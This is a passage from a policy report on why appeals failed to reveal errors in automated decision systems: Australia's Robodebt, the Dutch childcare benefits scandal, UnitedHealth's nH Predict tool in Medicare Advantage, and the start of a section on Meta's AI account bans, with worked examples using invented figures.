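| 20.4: publish important first-tier welfare rulings | Accepted, with a promise of legislation | In force under the law that created the new tribunal |
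| 21.1: a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman | Accepted, with a promise of legislation | Implemented, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission |

The firmest changes concern the tribunal and the Ombudsman. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. Kyrou described its powers while the law was still a bill. The tribunal must publish decisions that its president considers legally significant or important for government policy, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. Its leaders must look for systemic problems across cases, and the president must report them to ministers. The president can also send an important case to a senior panel, whose decision other members must normally take into account. The law also revived the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that could have examined the Robodebt rulings. The government had stopped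 funding the council in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt.

Kyrou believes these powers would have exposed the problem by March 2017. That seems plausible, because the department that lost would no longer choose what to publish. An agency could still settle a case before the panel decides it, as he concedes, but the president could warn ministers and the council anyway. The arrangement depends on somebody appealing and on the president recognising that a ruling matters.

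The duty to assist addresses the Ombudsman's reliance on officials' goodwill, but an official willing to lie may also be willing to break that duty. A companion recommendation, 21.2, could do more by giving the Ombudsman direct access to an agency's records. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the recommendations on agencies' responses to the Ombudsman are now in place, and it considered them enough to prevent a repeat of the conduct it found.

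The first steps of the feedback channel have had less attention. After the Royal Commission reported, Community Legal Centres Australia objected in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that debt letters still said little about why or how a person owed money. A recipient who cannot tell how the department calculated her debt may not notice an error, and the new tribunal will then never see her case.

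## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: when objections and courts did not help

Dutch parents who disputed a childcare benefit debt could take it to an independent court, but for years most judges sided with the tax authority. Its benefits office stopped payments to many families and demanded back years of benefit, often because of a small administrative mistake. It also branded some of these parents deliberate fraudsters. A parliamentary committee called this an unprecedented injustice in its report *Ongekend onrecht* (Tweede Kamer, 2020). The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

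### How a small shortfall became a debt for the whole year

Childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for formal childcare. About 583,000 households received it when the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the benefits office in 2020. The office pays in advance and settles the account once it knows the parents' income and the real cost of the care. Parents have to pay a share of the bill themselves, because otherwise an agency could inflate its prices and offer them free care at the state's expense.

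The office enforced the condition with an "all-or-nothing" rule. If a parent could not show that she had paid her full share, she lost the benefit for the whole year. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and the parent owes €2,000. She can prove that she paid the agency €11,500, so €500 is missing. (The figures are invented.)

| | All-or-nothing rule | Proportional rule |
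|---|---|---|
| Share of the cost she can prove | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Benefit due | €0 | €9,583 |
| Amount to repay | €10,000 | €417 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule she repays 24 times as much. She no longer has the €10,000, because she has already passed it on to the agency. If this happened four years in a row, she would owe €40,000. Some real demands were much larger. In *Speech Michiel van Nispen* (2024), the chair of a later parliamentary inquiry quoted Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a mother whom the tax authority had told to repay €125,000.

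If the office decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, it also refused to let her pay in instalments.

### What the risk model did

From 2013 the benefits office used a risk classification model to choose which applications its staff should check. The model was trained on earlier applications that had turned out to be correct or incorrect. It used data about the applicant, such as income and household circumstances, to give each application a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. An official could see that the model had selected an application but not why, so she could not dismiss a weak reason for suspicion or tell the parent what needed explaining.

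From 2016 to 2018, the model also took into account whether the applicant was Dutch. The benefit depends on lawful residence, but the office could have checked that directly instead of counting foreign nationality towards suspicion. The data protection authority objected to this use of nationality in its 2020 investigation, and in a decision of 25 November 2021 it fined the finance minister, as head of the tax authority, €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021)). Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports that the office also kept and used data on Dutch citizens' second nationality, which it should have erased in January 2014.

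The office stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed its staff to handle a growing number of objections and complaints instead of checking more applications, not because anyone had found the model unfair. It abandoned the model for good in July 2020 because the model did not meet data protection rules.

### Separating the model from the rule and the fraud teams

Accounts of the scandal often blame "the algorithm" for everything, but several things harmed parents, and different bodies investigated them:

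| Cause | What it determined | Who investigated it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | Which individual applications staff checked | Data protection authority |
| Fraud teams | Which groups of parents lost their payments together | Parliamentary committee |
| All-or-nothing rule | How much a parent had to repay | Parliamentary committee and the Council of State |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | Whether she could repay in instalments | Parliamentary committee |

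The fraud teams could choose targets without a risk score. A unit known as CAF investigated childcare agencies that it suspected of helping parents to cheat. Under its "80/20" approach, the unit assumed that most of a suspect agency's clients were guilty and accepted that honest parents would suffer with them. In the CAF 11 case, the office stopped the benefit of a few hundred families in 2014 because they used the same childminding agency. The risk model did not include nationality until two years later, so that indicator cannot explain why these families lost their benefit. Nationality may still have influenced other fraud investigations, because staff also used it to search for suspects.

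The model and the all-or-nothing rule caused the harm together. Suppose the model raises a parent's chance of a check from 2% to 10%, and every check finds the €500 shortfall from the example. Her expected repayment then rises from €200 to €1,000 under the all-or-nothing rule, and from about €8 to €42 under a proportional one. The model makes her five times as likely to face a demand in both cases, but the rule determines whether that demand is large enough to ruin her.

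These investigations did not establish how many parents got into trouble because of the model. The parliamentary committee left risk profiles and blacklists outside its remit, and the data protection authority examined whether the office had used nationality lawfully, not how many false debts resulted. A model without nationality data would still have sent parents to officials who applied the same harsh rule. But the office's model could still have added to the harm. If it sent more foreign parents to be checked, officials applied the rule to them more often, and the extra mistakes found among them could have trained the model to flag similar parents.

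### Objecting without knowing what was wrong

A parent who disagreed with a decision first had to file an objection with the benefits office itself. She could then go to a district court, and from there to the Council of State, the highest court for such cases.

Many parents could not tell what they had done wrong. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the state secretary responsible for compensation, Sandra Palmen, lists five signs by which officials now recognise that the office was biased against a parent:

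- it stopped her benefit without assessing her individually
- it asked for too wide a range of documents
- it subjected her to a "zero tolerance" investigation
- it noticed that information was missing but did not ask for it
- it cut or refused the benefit over the slightest irregularity

These failings make an objection very hard to win. Suppose the parent with the €500 shortfall did pay the money but has mislaid the bank statement that proves it. A letter asks for all her documents, so she sends forty pages without that statement. The office notices that it is missing but rejects her claim without telling her so, and she objects by sending the same forty pages again.

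The office often missed the legal deadlines for deciding objections, and a parent whose payments had stopped still had to pay for childcare while she waited. If she could not afford it, she might have to give up work. Having a job is one of the usual conditions for the benefit, so the delay could also make her ineligible for it in future.

Parents and judges also depended on the office for the case files. The parliamentary committee found that officials were not guided by openness and completeness when they compiled files for court cases. In several instances, the government had disclosed information late, in part or not at all because it wanted a particular legal or political outcome. The committee found the same fault in answers to members of parliament and in the replies to its own requests, which were slow and sometimes incomplete.

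Parents withdrew over a quarter of their appeals in the district courts, 21.2% before the hearing and 5.1% at or after it. Schuurmans (2021), a professor of administrative law, was shocked by figures like these because Dutch administrative courts pride themselves on being easy to use. Some of these parents may have withdrawn because the office gave in. But whatever the reason, a withdrawn appeal produces no judgment, so the office learns nothing about its rule from it.

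### Why the courts did not correct the rule

The Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing rule from 2011 until October 2019, according to Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire*. Most district judges followed the Council. *Mens of computer* (Bolhuis, 2021) summarises the courts' later review of their own conduct, which found that most judges saw little room for a milder approach, even when they thought the outcome was disproportionate for the person in front of them. A small minority, mainly in Rotterdam and The Hague, departed from the Council's line, but the Council took years to change its position.

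The judges had some grounds for thinking they were just applying a harsh law. Van de Beeten and Van de Beeten (2021) note in *Driemaal is geen scheepsrecht* that the tax authority based its practice on the Childcare Act. Parliament had passed the law without a hardship clause, which would have let officials make exceptions. The later inquiry concluded in the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) that wrong choices in designing, introducing, carrying out and amending legislation had laid the basis for much of the misery. Van Ettekoven (2021), who chaired the Council's judicial division, remarked that it was decidedly unusual for a parliamentary committee to pass legal judgment on the highest administrative court.

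The best evidence against this defence is that the Council itself changed course. On 23 October 2019 it ruled that the office could set the benefit in proportion to what a parent had paid, although parliament had not changed the law since the Council's earlier rulings. The 2020 committee also concluded that the law did not require such rigid enforcement, and that the courts had made an essential contribution to keeping it in place. In November 2021 the Council published a review of its own conduct, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken*. The Council apologised to the parents in a letter to parliament and wrote that they had deserved better legal protection.

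Courts are supposed to examine the merits when an agency will not. In these cases, they mostly checked whether the office had applied the rule correctly, and it often had. The parent in the example could not prove the last €500. Most judges thought the law had already settled whether it was proportionate for her to lose €10,000 over it.

This did more damage than having no court at all, because the office could take its victories as proof that it was acting properly. An example with invented numbers illustrates how weak that evidence was. If an official thinks the rule is equally likely to be fair or unfair, and judges would back the office in 95% of cases under a fair rule and 90% under an unfair one, a win should raise her confidence that the rule is fair only from 50% to about 51%. Yet one of the 2020 committee's explanations for why the government had put off a solution for so long was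 that the practice had stood up in court.

Judges also saw one file at a time. A family's file showed that a receipt was missing, but it might not mention the hundreds of other families whose payments the office had stopped because they used the same childcare agency. In Robodebt, the tribunal found the fault, but the department kept the rulings to itself. The Dutch benefits office had less need to hide anything because the highest court agreed with it.

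### Warnings inside the government

Some officials reached the right conclusion years before the Council of State did. In 2013 staff at the benefits office decided it was disproportionate to refuse a whole year's benefit over the slightest shortfall in payment. They planned to handle such cases differently, but the plan petered out. In August that year an official at the Ministry of Social Affairs also warned that full recovery was a severe punishment for parents who had not known they were doing anything wrong. Letters about the problem reached the minister, Lodewijk Asscher, between December 2013 and June 2014.

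The division of responsibility between two ministries helps explain why so little happened. The Ministry of Social Affairs was responsible for childcare policy, but the benefits office belonged to the Ministry of Finance. The committee found that the Ministry of Social Affairs had fallen far short in its responsibility for the policy. It added that for too long nobody at the top of the civil service or the government had both understood how serious the problems were and taken responsibility for the whole.

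On 10 March 2017 Sandra Palmen, the benefits office's legal coordinator, drafted a memo about a recent Council of State ruling. In it she strongly criticized how the office had treated the CAF 11 families and advised compensating them. Managers did not act on the memo, and the government did not decide to compensate these families until November 2019. Palmen now runs the compensation operation as state secretary.

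In the memo, an expert who had read the ruling and understood what it meant for other families proposed a remedy to people who could have carried it out, so the long delay is hard to explain as a failure to notice or report the problem. The committee listed fear of financial, legal and publicity consequences among the reasons for the delay, and compensating one group would have invited claims from others.

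### How outsiders brought it into the open

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, represented parents who had used the agency in the CAF 11 case. She could compare their files and saw the pattern that a judge with a single file would miss. The National Ombudsman then investigated and reported in August 2017 that the tax authority had left several hundred families in an impossible position for a long time, with serious money problems and great uncertainty.

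The government treated the Ombudsman's report as describing one isolated case whose problems it had already solved. This reading suited the government, but the report did cover only that case, so it could not show how widely the same practices had spread.

Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws obtained documents and published what they found. The government made their work harder by repeatedly giving parliament late, incomplete or incorrect information. In November 2019 an official advisory committee concluded that the office had shown institutional bias in the CAF 11 case. In March 2020 that committee and the government's auditors reported that the problems went well beyond that case, and that the rules were too harsh.

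Leijten, who had campaigned on the subject, later sat on the parliamentary committee that wrote the 2020 report. The committee's mixed membership limited the risk of a one-sided report. In *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, Van Dam (2020) names eight members from eight different parties or lists, including some from the governing coalition.

It is hard to say which of these people forced the correction. A Council of State ruling prompted the government to set up the advisory committee, so the courts did contribute in the end. But by then the lawyer, the Ombudsman, the politicians and the journalists had spent years collecting cases and documents that the government had failed to compile itself.

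### Compensation in 2026

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average was about €40,400. Many can claim more for further damage, such as lost income or the loss of a home.

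Listening to parents changed many decisions. About 14,740 of the parents recognised had failed a quick first check and succeeded only after a fuller assessment, in which a caseworker recorded their story. Parents can also object to the new decisions. Of the objections it ruled on, the compensation agency upheld 21% in full and 16% in part. Nearly half of all completed objections ended without a ruling, often because the parent and the agency settled.

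The number of real victims is in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven sources close to the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, which would be almost half of those recognised. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that, according to NRC, senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, which delayed help for the real victims.

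Palmen called the NRC account incorrect and incomplete. The dispute is partly about parents whose benefit the office had stopped because, according to its records, they had not replied to a letter. If officials could not show that the office had sent the letter, this could count in the parent's favour. Records of sent letters do exist, but Palmen argues that they show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent responded. Settling the dispute would require reassessing everyone, and she refuses to put parents through that. Her reason is humane, but without reassessment the figure of 43,753 is a count of recognised claims and not a reliable count of families harmed. The figure also excludes anyone who never applied.

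The government aims to compensate every parent financially by the end of 2027. By 1 June 2026 it had received more than 20,000 claims for further damage, and it expected about 26,000. A foundation that handles many of these claims was completing about 300 a month in September but needed to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

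Parents waiting for a decision can ask a court to impose a penalty payment for each day the government is late. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive. Palmen accepted that the system could not cope with the number of parents and that its delays were unlawful.

The courts are also still deciding who counts as a victim. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children, and a week later three members of parliament asked the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

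## US Medicare Advantage: what few appeals can and cannot reveal

In Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the US government's health insurance for older people, patients and their doctors appeal only about one in nine refusals of coverage. Most of these appeals succeed, whereas the Dutch parents who took their benefit debts to court mostly lost. Appeals reveal very little about the refusals that nobody challenged, so they can't support critics' conclusion that an algorithm at UnitedHealth, the largest insurer in this market, is wrong 90% of the time.

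### How an insurer ends a nursing-home stay

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans under contract with a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). About 33 million people were enrolled in these plans in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF of data that insurers must report. Almost all of them need prior authorisation for some services, meaning the insurer must agree to pay before they receive the care. When a patient moves from hospital to a nursing home to recover, the insurer can also review the stay while it is under way and stop paying.

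Medicare Advantage insurers receive premiums and federal funding, and they keep what they do not spend on care. Congress intended the plans to hold down costs, so refusing unnecessary care is part of their job. But by law, they may not apply stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare does. Traditional Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility if, among other things, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only as an inpatient there.

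nH Predict, the disputed algorithm, estimates something slightly different. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that began managing recovery care for UnitedHealth's members in July 2019 and that UnitedHealth bought the next year. The tool compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how long she will stay and when she will leave. That is a proxy for how long she needs care. Some of the earlier patients may have stayed longer than necessary, and others may have left because their insurer stopped paying.

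### What each side says about the tool

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing-home care from 1 to 20 July and then stopped. According to his estate's lawsuit, his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), his estate and seven other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to override patients' doctors. Citing the news site STAT, they also allege that staff had to keep stays within 1% of the projected number of days or face discipline. For a projected stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours, though individual stays could vary more if the target was an average.

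UnitedHealth denies this. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar staff) can approve care but cannot refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who, the company says, apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan the patient's discharge and to help set dates for reviewing the stay.

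Even on this account, the tool could affect who loses coverage. As an invented example, suppose a patient meets Medicare's criteria until day 20, and each review before then carries a 10% risk of a mistaken refusal. If a short estimate leads the coordinator to review her on days 10 and 15, her risk is 19%, compared with 10% if she is reviewed only once, on day 18. The short estimate would nearly double her risk of a mistaken refusal, even though a physician makes every decision to refuse. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the final schedule themselves, so the estimate's effect depends on how often they depart from the estimate.

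In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for recovery care had more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict, according to a summary in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). The increase gives some reason to look closer, but the comparison can't isolate the algorithm's effect because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures. A higher denial rate also doesn't establish that the added denials were wrong.

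### Where the 90% and the 0.2% come from

The complaint alleges that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" and that UnitedHealth keeps using it because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but neither number measures nH Predict's accuracy.

The plaintiffs allege that 90% of denials are reversed when appealed. They give no source and make the claim "upon information and belief", which lawyers write when they believe something but cannot yet prove it. For prior authorisation alone, they put the share at over 80%, citing a statement by Senator Richard Blumenthal at a 2023 hearing. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies that either figure describes its own decisions.

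Even a correct reversal rate would cover only the denials that people appealed. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, pointed out in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the 90% error rate rests on challenged denials. The article appeared in late September, when "breaking" posts about the figure were circulating again, nearly three years after the lawsuit began. The patients in the complaint had much less success. Lokken's appeals failed, and so did most of the next four patients' appeals. But people who win and stay covered have little reason to sue, so these cases can't establish the true rate either.

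The complaint takes its 0.2% figure from a different market. It cites KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*, which covers insurance that people buy for themselves on the government website HealthCare.gov. Consumers there appealed less than 0.2% of denied claims, which were bills for care they had already received. The complaint presents this share of claims as a share of policyholders and applies it to elderly patients whose care an insurer is about to cut off. The figure is also out of date, since KFF found that consumers in that market appealed about 1% of denied claims in 2023.

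The appeal rate for prior authorisation in Medicare Advantage was 11.5% in 2024, more than 50 times the complaint's figure. The rate for nursing-home stays might be higher or lower, but insurers do not have to report appeals by type of service.

### What 4.1 million denials can show

KFF's data for 2024 cover every kind of prior authorisation at every Medicare Advantage insurer. They do not report cases involving nH Predict separately, but they are sufficient to work out what can be learned from appeals.

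Insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, or about 471,500, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those, or about 380,500. Appeals therefore showed that 9.3% of all denials were wrong. Nobody re-examined the other 3.63 million. The true error rate depends almost entirely on them:

share of denials that were wrong = 9.3% + 88.5% × (error rate among denials that nobody appealed)

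Appeal data alone are compatible with any share of wrong denials from 9.3%, if every unappealed denial was right, to about 98%, if every unappealed denial was wrong. The other 2% are the roughly 91,000 denials that insurers upheld on appeal. If just one in ten of the unappealed denials was wrong, about 363,000 errors were never appealed, nearly as many as were corrected on appeal.

The lower limit of 9.3% may overstate the share of denials that were insurers' own misjudgements. KFF cautions that a denial may be overturned only because the first request lacked the required documents. In that case the insurer was right to refuse on the evidence it had, although the patient still had to wait for care she was entitled to. If half the overturned denials were of this kind, the lower limit would fall to 4.6%. An insurer that wanted to improve would need to tell these cases from misjudgements to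 know whether to make its form clearer or improve its reviewers or tool.

Appeals also don't reveal mistakes in the patient's favour, because patients have no reason to appeal when insurers approve their requests in full. Insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full that year.

### Do the strongest cases reach appeal?

It is tempting to assume that the unappealed denials were wrong about as often as the appealed ones. That would be fair if people appealed at random, but they choose whether to appeal. The table takes 1,000 denials and two invented situations that would produce the same appeal statistics:

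| | Patients can tell when a denial is wrong | Patients appeal almost at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 150 | 800 |
| Of these, appealed and overturned | 93 | 93 |
| Correct denials | 850 | 200 |
| Of these, appealed and upheld | 22 | 22 |
| Appeal rate | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Overturn rate | 81% | 81% |
| True error rate | 15% | 80% |

An insurer would put the small number of appeals in the first column, arguing that doctors know the coverage rules and have little reason to spend time on a hopeless appeal. The plaintiffs would put it in the second column, or a worse one, arguing that the patients with the greatest need may be the least able to appeal.

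Some of KFF's figures are evidence against the insurers, though weak. Between 2019 and 2024, the appeal rate rose from 7.5% to 11.5%. If people had been appealing only their strongest cases, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the overturn rate should have dropped, but it stayed above 80% every year. The evidence is weak because membership also grew by half and insurers changed which services needed authorisation. It is also of little use in judging the 88.5% of denials that people still didn't appeal in 2024.

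The overturn rate also depends on the reviewers. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the health department's inspector general has suggested this makes plans review the first appeal more carefully. In 2025 large Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% on the HealthCare.gov market. Neither of those has the automatic outside review. A low overturn rate can therefore mean that an insurer was careful in its original denials or that it didn't review the appeals properly.

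### Newer figures that cannot be compared

The reported denial rate rose from 7.7% in 2024 to 12% in 2025, and the overturn rate fell from 80.7% to 67%, but the definitions also changed. The 2025 figures cover only the six largest insurers, which have 69% of the market's members, and leave out urgent requests. The overturn rate is now supposed to combine all levels of appeal, including outside review, while the 2024 rate covered appeals to the insurer itself.

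KFF also had to weight the insurers' percentages by membership when averaging them, because insurers did not have to publish how many requests they received. This gives UnitedHealth's high refusal rate more weight than averaging by requests would. In 2024 UnitedHealth had 1.0 request per member and refused 12.8% of requests, the highest rate of any large insurer. Humana had 2.2 requests per member and refused 5.8%, so both refused about 13 requests per 100 members. UnitedHealth requires authorisation for fewer services and exempts some reliable doctors, so the requests it does review are probably more doubtful.

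Nobody can repeat the 9.3% to 98% calculation for 2025 without the number of appeals. CMS has proposed requiring insurers to publish the counts, though not by type of service. More detailed Medicare Advantage reporting may become mandatory from the 2027 plan year.

### Why people do not appeal

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who study public policy, divide the burden of dealing with a bureaucracy into learning the rules, complying with them, and coping with the stress. All three appear in the Lokken case, mostly in the plaintiffs' account.

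A patient must decide whether to appeal before she sees the detailed reasons for ending her coverage. When coverage of a nursing-home stay is about to end, she gets a short notice, and under federal rules she gets the detailed explanation only if she appeals. The plaintiffs allege that employees also refused to release nH Predict's reports, calling them proprietary. Glennette Kell, a plaintiff recovering from emergency leg surgery, says she asked after each denial which doctor had made the decision and never got a name.

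A patient has to appeal while ill, and waiting is expensive. Kell's coverage was due to end on 16 September 2023, and she won her appeal on 27 September. Staying for those eleven days would have put about $4,100 at risk, based on the $372 a day that another plaintiff's nursing home charged. Help makes a difference. A hospital case worker appealed for Darlene Buckner, who had just had open-heart surgery, and won within two days. By then Buckner had gone home, so she needed a new referral and did not enter a nursing home until 21 November, five days after she left hospital. Frank Perry had help that few patients have, because his wife is a physician. She telephoned UnitedHealth to dispute a refusal, and it approved his rehabilitation.

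The effort can also wear people down. After Kell had another operation that November, her doctor again referred her to a nursing home. She went home instead because she expected UnitedHealth to refuse. Her decision led to no denial or appeal, so it is missing from every figure in this section.

### Winning an appeal and losing coverage again

Kell had reason to be pessimistic. According to the complaint, she received a second denial letter the day before she won her first appeal, and UnitedHealth notified her of another denial on 5 October. She appealed again and lost. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth tells its staff to issue a new denial immediately after every successful appeal so that patients eventually give up.

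UnitedHealth denies having such a policy, but in its answer to the complaint it confirmed that Perry received a notice on 10 May 2023 that his coverage would end, that a reviewer overturned the notice on 13 May, and that UnitedHealth issued another on 15 May. Patients' needs change as they recover, and a successful appeal does not entitle them to stay indefinitely. Perry lost both his appeals against the second notice, but two days is a short time for his condition to have changed much.

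Medicare patients must normally go through four levels of appeal before they can sue: an independent reviewer, the same reviewer again, an administrative law judge and the Medicare Appeals Council. None of the plaintiffs had finished. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excused them in its February 2025 *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), partly because going without care could cause harm that later payment would not undo. Judge John Tunheim also considered further appeals futile if the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Besides the repeated denials, they allege that UnitedHealth pays the few claims that get near the last level of appeal, so that none produces a final decision a court could review. The Australian department behind Robodebt avoided rulings in much the same way, by conceding individual cases.

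At that stage a judge must take the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling did not find that UnitedHealth had done either thing. The judge also dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two are about the contract. UnitedHealth promises in its policy documents that its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions, and the plaintiffs say an algorithm made them. A verdict would therefore settle who made the decisions, but not necessarily how many of them were wrong.

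### What UnitedHealth has to disclose

The court's order of 9 March 2026 could reveal more than the verdict. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on these subjects, among others:

- the design goals and expected benefits of nH Predict, and whether its makers meant it to replace physicians' judgement
- policies and training on nursing-home claims since January 2017, before the tool arrived
- the savings that UnitedHealth expected in recovery care when it bought naviHealth
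- how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommend care
- what its internal AI Review Board made of the tool

It need not disclose the tool's data, rules or source code. So the plaintiffs could find an instruction to follow the tool's estimates, but they cannot rerun the tool to check their accuracy.

By September 2026 the court had not decided whether the case could proceed on behalf of all affected members. UnitedHealth Group wanted to add the defence that regulators had approved its rates. It argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion for Leave to Amend* (2026) that the plaintiffs had revealed only in April that they were seeking damages based on those rates. The plaintiffs objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. The magistrate judge allowed the change on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts,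 according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). Three patients who were suing in their own names in 2024, including Perry, have died, and their estates have taken over their claims.

### What an unappealed error costs the insurer

An insurer that wrongly refuses care saves the cost of that care if the patient doesn't appeal. If the patient appeals and wins, the insurer pays what it already owed plus the expense of handling the appeal, so it loses little by having refused. If all the cases cost the same, the insurer in the first column of the table above ends up paying for 62% of the care it wrongly refused, and in the second column for 12%.

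When few patients appeal, insurers have less information about their errors and less incentive to learn from them. Finding the errors among 3.63 million unappealed denials would cost insurers money, and correcting them would cost more. Independent reviewers can restore one patient's benefits but cannot order an insurer to change its tool. If a tool like nH Predict were trained on stays that ended because the insurer stopped paying, it could predict those shorter stays as the normal length of care.

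Insurers have some reasons to avoid ending care too early. They also pay for hospital treatment, so a patient who goes home too soon and falls can cost more than another week in a nursing home. Buckner was back in hospital within two weeks of leaving it. Insurers also face pressure from regulators and bad publicity. Members can switch plans, but this threat is weaker than in most markets because an insurer may save money when a member leaves during an expensive recovery.

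### AI review in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorisation far less often. On 1 January 2026, CMS began testing wider use of it in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. The programme, WISeR, uses AI and other technology to review requests for a few services that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud or abuse, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some pain treatments.

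Earlier data from traditional Medicare suggest how little appeals may reveal about errors. In 2022 it refused 72,029 requests. People appealed 6.4% of the refusals, and reviewers overturned 28.7% of those, or 1,323. That overturn rate is much lower than Medicare Advantage's, but it doesn't show that traditional Medicare made fewer errors. Its error rate could be anywhere from 1.8%, if every unappealed refusal was correct, to about 95%, if none were. This range is even wider than the one for Medicare Advantage.

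Savings don't measure accuracy either. CMS extended an earlier prior authorisation scheme, for non-emergency ambulance trips, nationwide after it saved about $650 million over four years. CMS was also supposed to check that patients kept their access to care. That check is essential because a wrongful refusal saves as much money as a justified one. Reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed would distinguish wrongful refusals from justified ones.

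## Meta: account bans decided and reviewed by AI

When Meta bans someone from Facebook or Instagram, that person usually has to ask Meta itself to reconsider, whereas a Medicare Advantage patient who loses a first appeal automatically gets an independent reviewer. Since March 2026, Meta has been handing more of its moderation to AI. It says its newer models make fewer mistakes than people do. That may be true, but it depends on what Meta counts as a mistake, and banned users have few ways to influence what it counts.

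### From flag to closure

Much of what outsiders know about the process comes from the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes two ways to lose an account. Under the strikes system, Meta removes a post that breaks its rules and may record a strike, which expires after a year. The first strike usually brings only a warning, later ones bring restrictions, and at a certain number Meta disables the account permanently. Under the other system, "one and done", Meta disables the account after a single grave violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material.

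Instagram's only intermediate penalty is a ban on live broadcasting, which is available only to users with more than 1,000 followers. Many people therefore feel no effect from their strikes until they lose their account.

Automated systems flag some accounts, and users report others. When a user reports an account, Meta checks its name, profile picture, strike history and a limited number of recent posts. A ban can also spread to linked accounts. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes a journalist in Berlin, Fran Soza Martínez, who lost two Instagram accounts because Meta had taken down the Facebook account linked to them. When he followed the link to appeal, he saw a notice that his documents were under review, although he had not submitted any.

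Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells her case from a New York Times report. In March 2026, Meta notified her that it had flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion, saying she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal. It told her that it would permanently delete all her information and added, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

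Constantin calls this refusal automated, but its wording doesn't show whether a person read her appeal. The other evidence conflicts. In March 2026, Meta (2026) promised that people would "continue to play a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. In June the Financial Times reported that human reviewers usually handled users' appeals, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). But many users told the Oversight Board that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, which is hardly enough time for a person to read one. When Ströbele Romero asked whether human oversight of appeals was guaranteed, Meta did not answer.

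"A key role" could mean that a person decides every appeal, or that people design the system and check some of its results. AI probably decides some appeals alone, but the share is unknown outside the company.

### Replacing the reviewers

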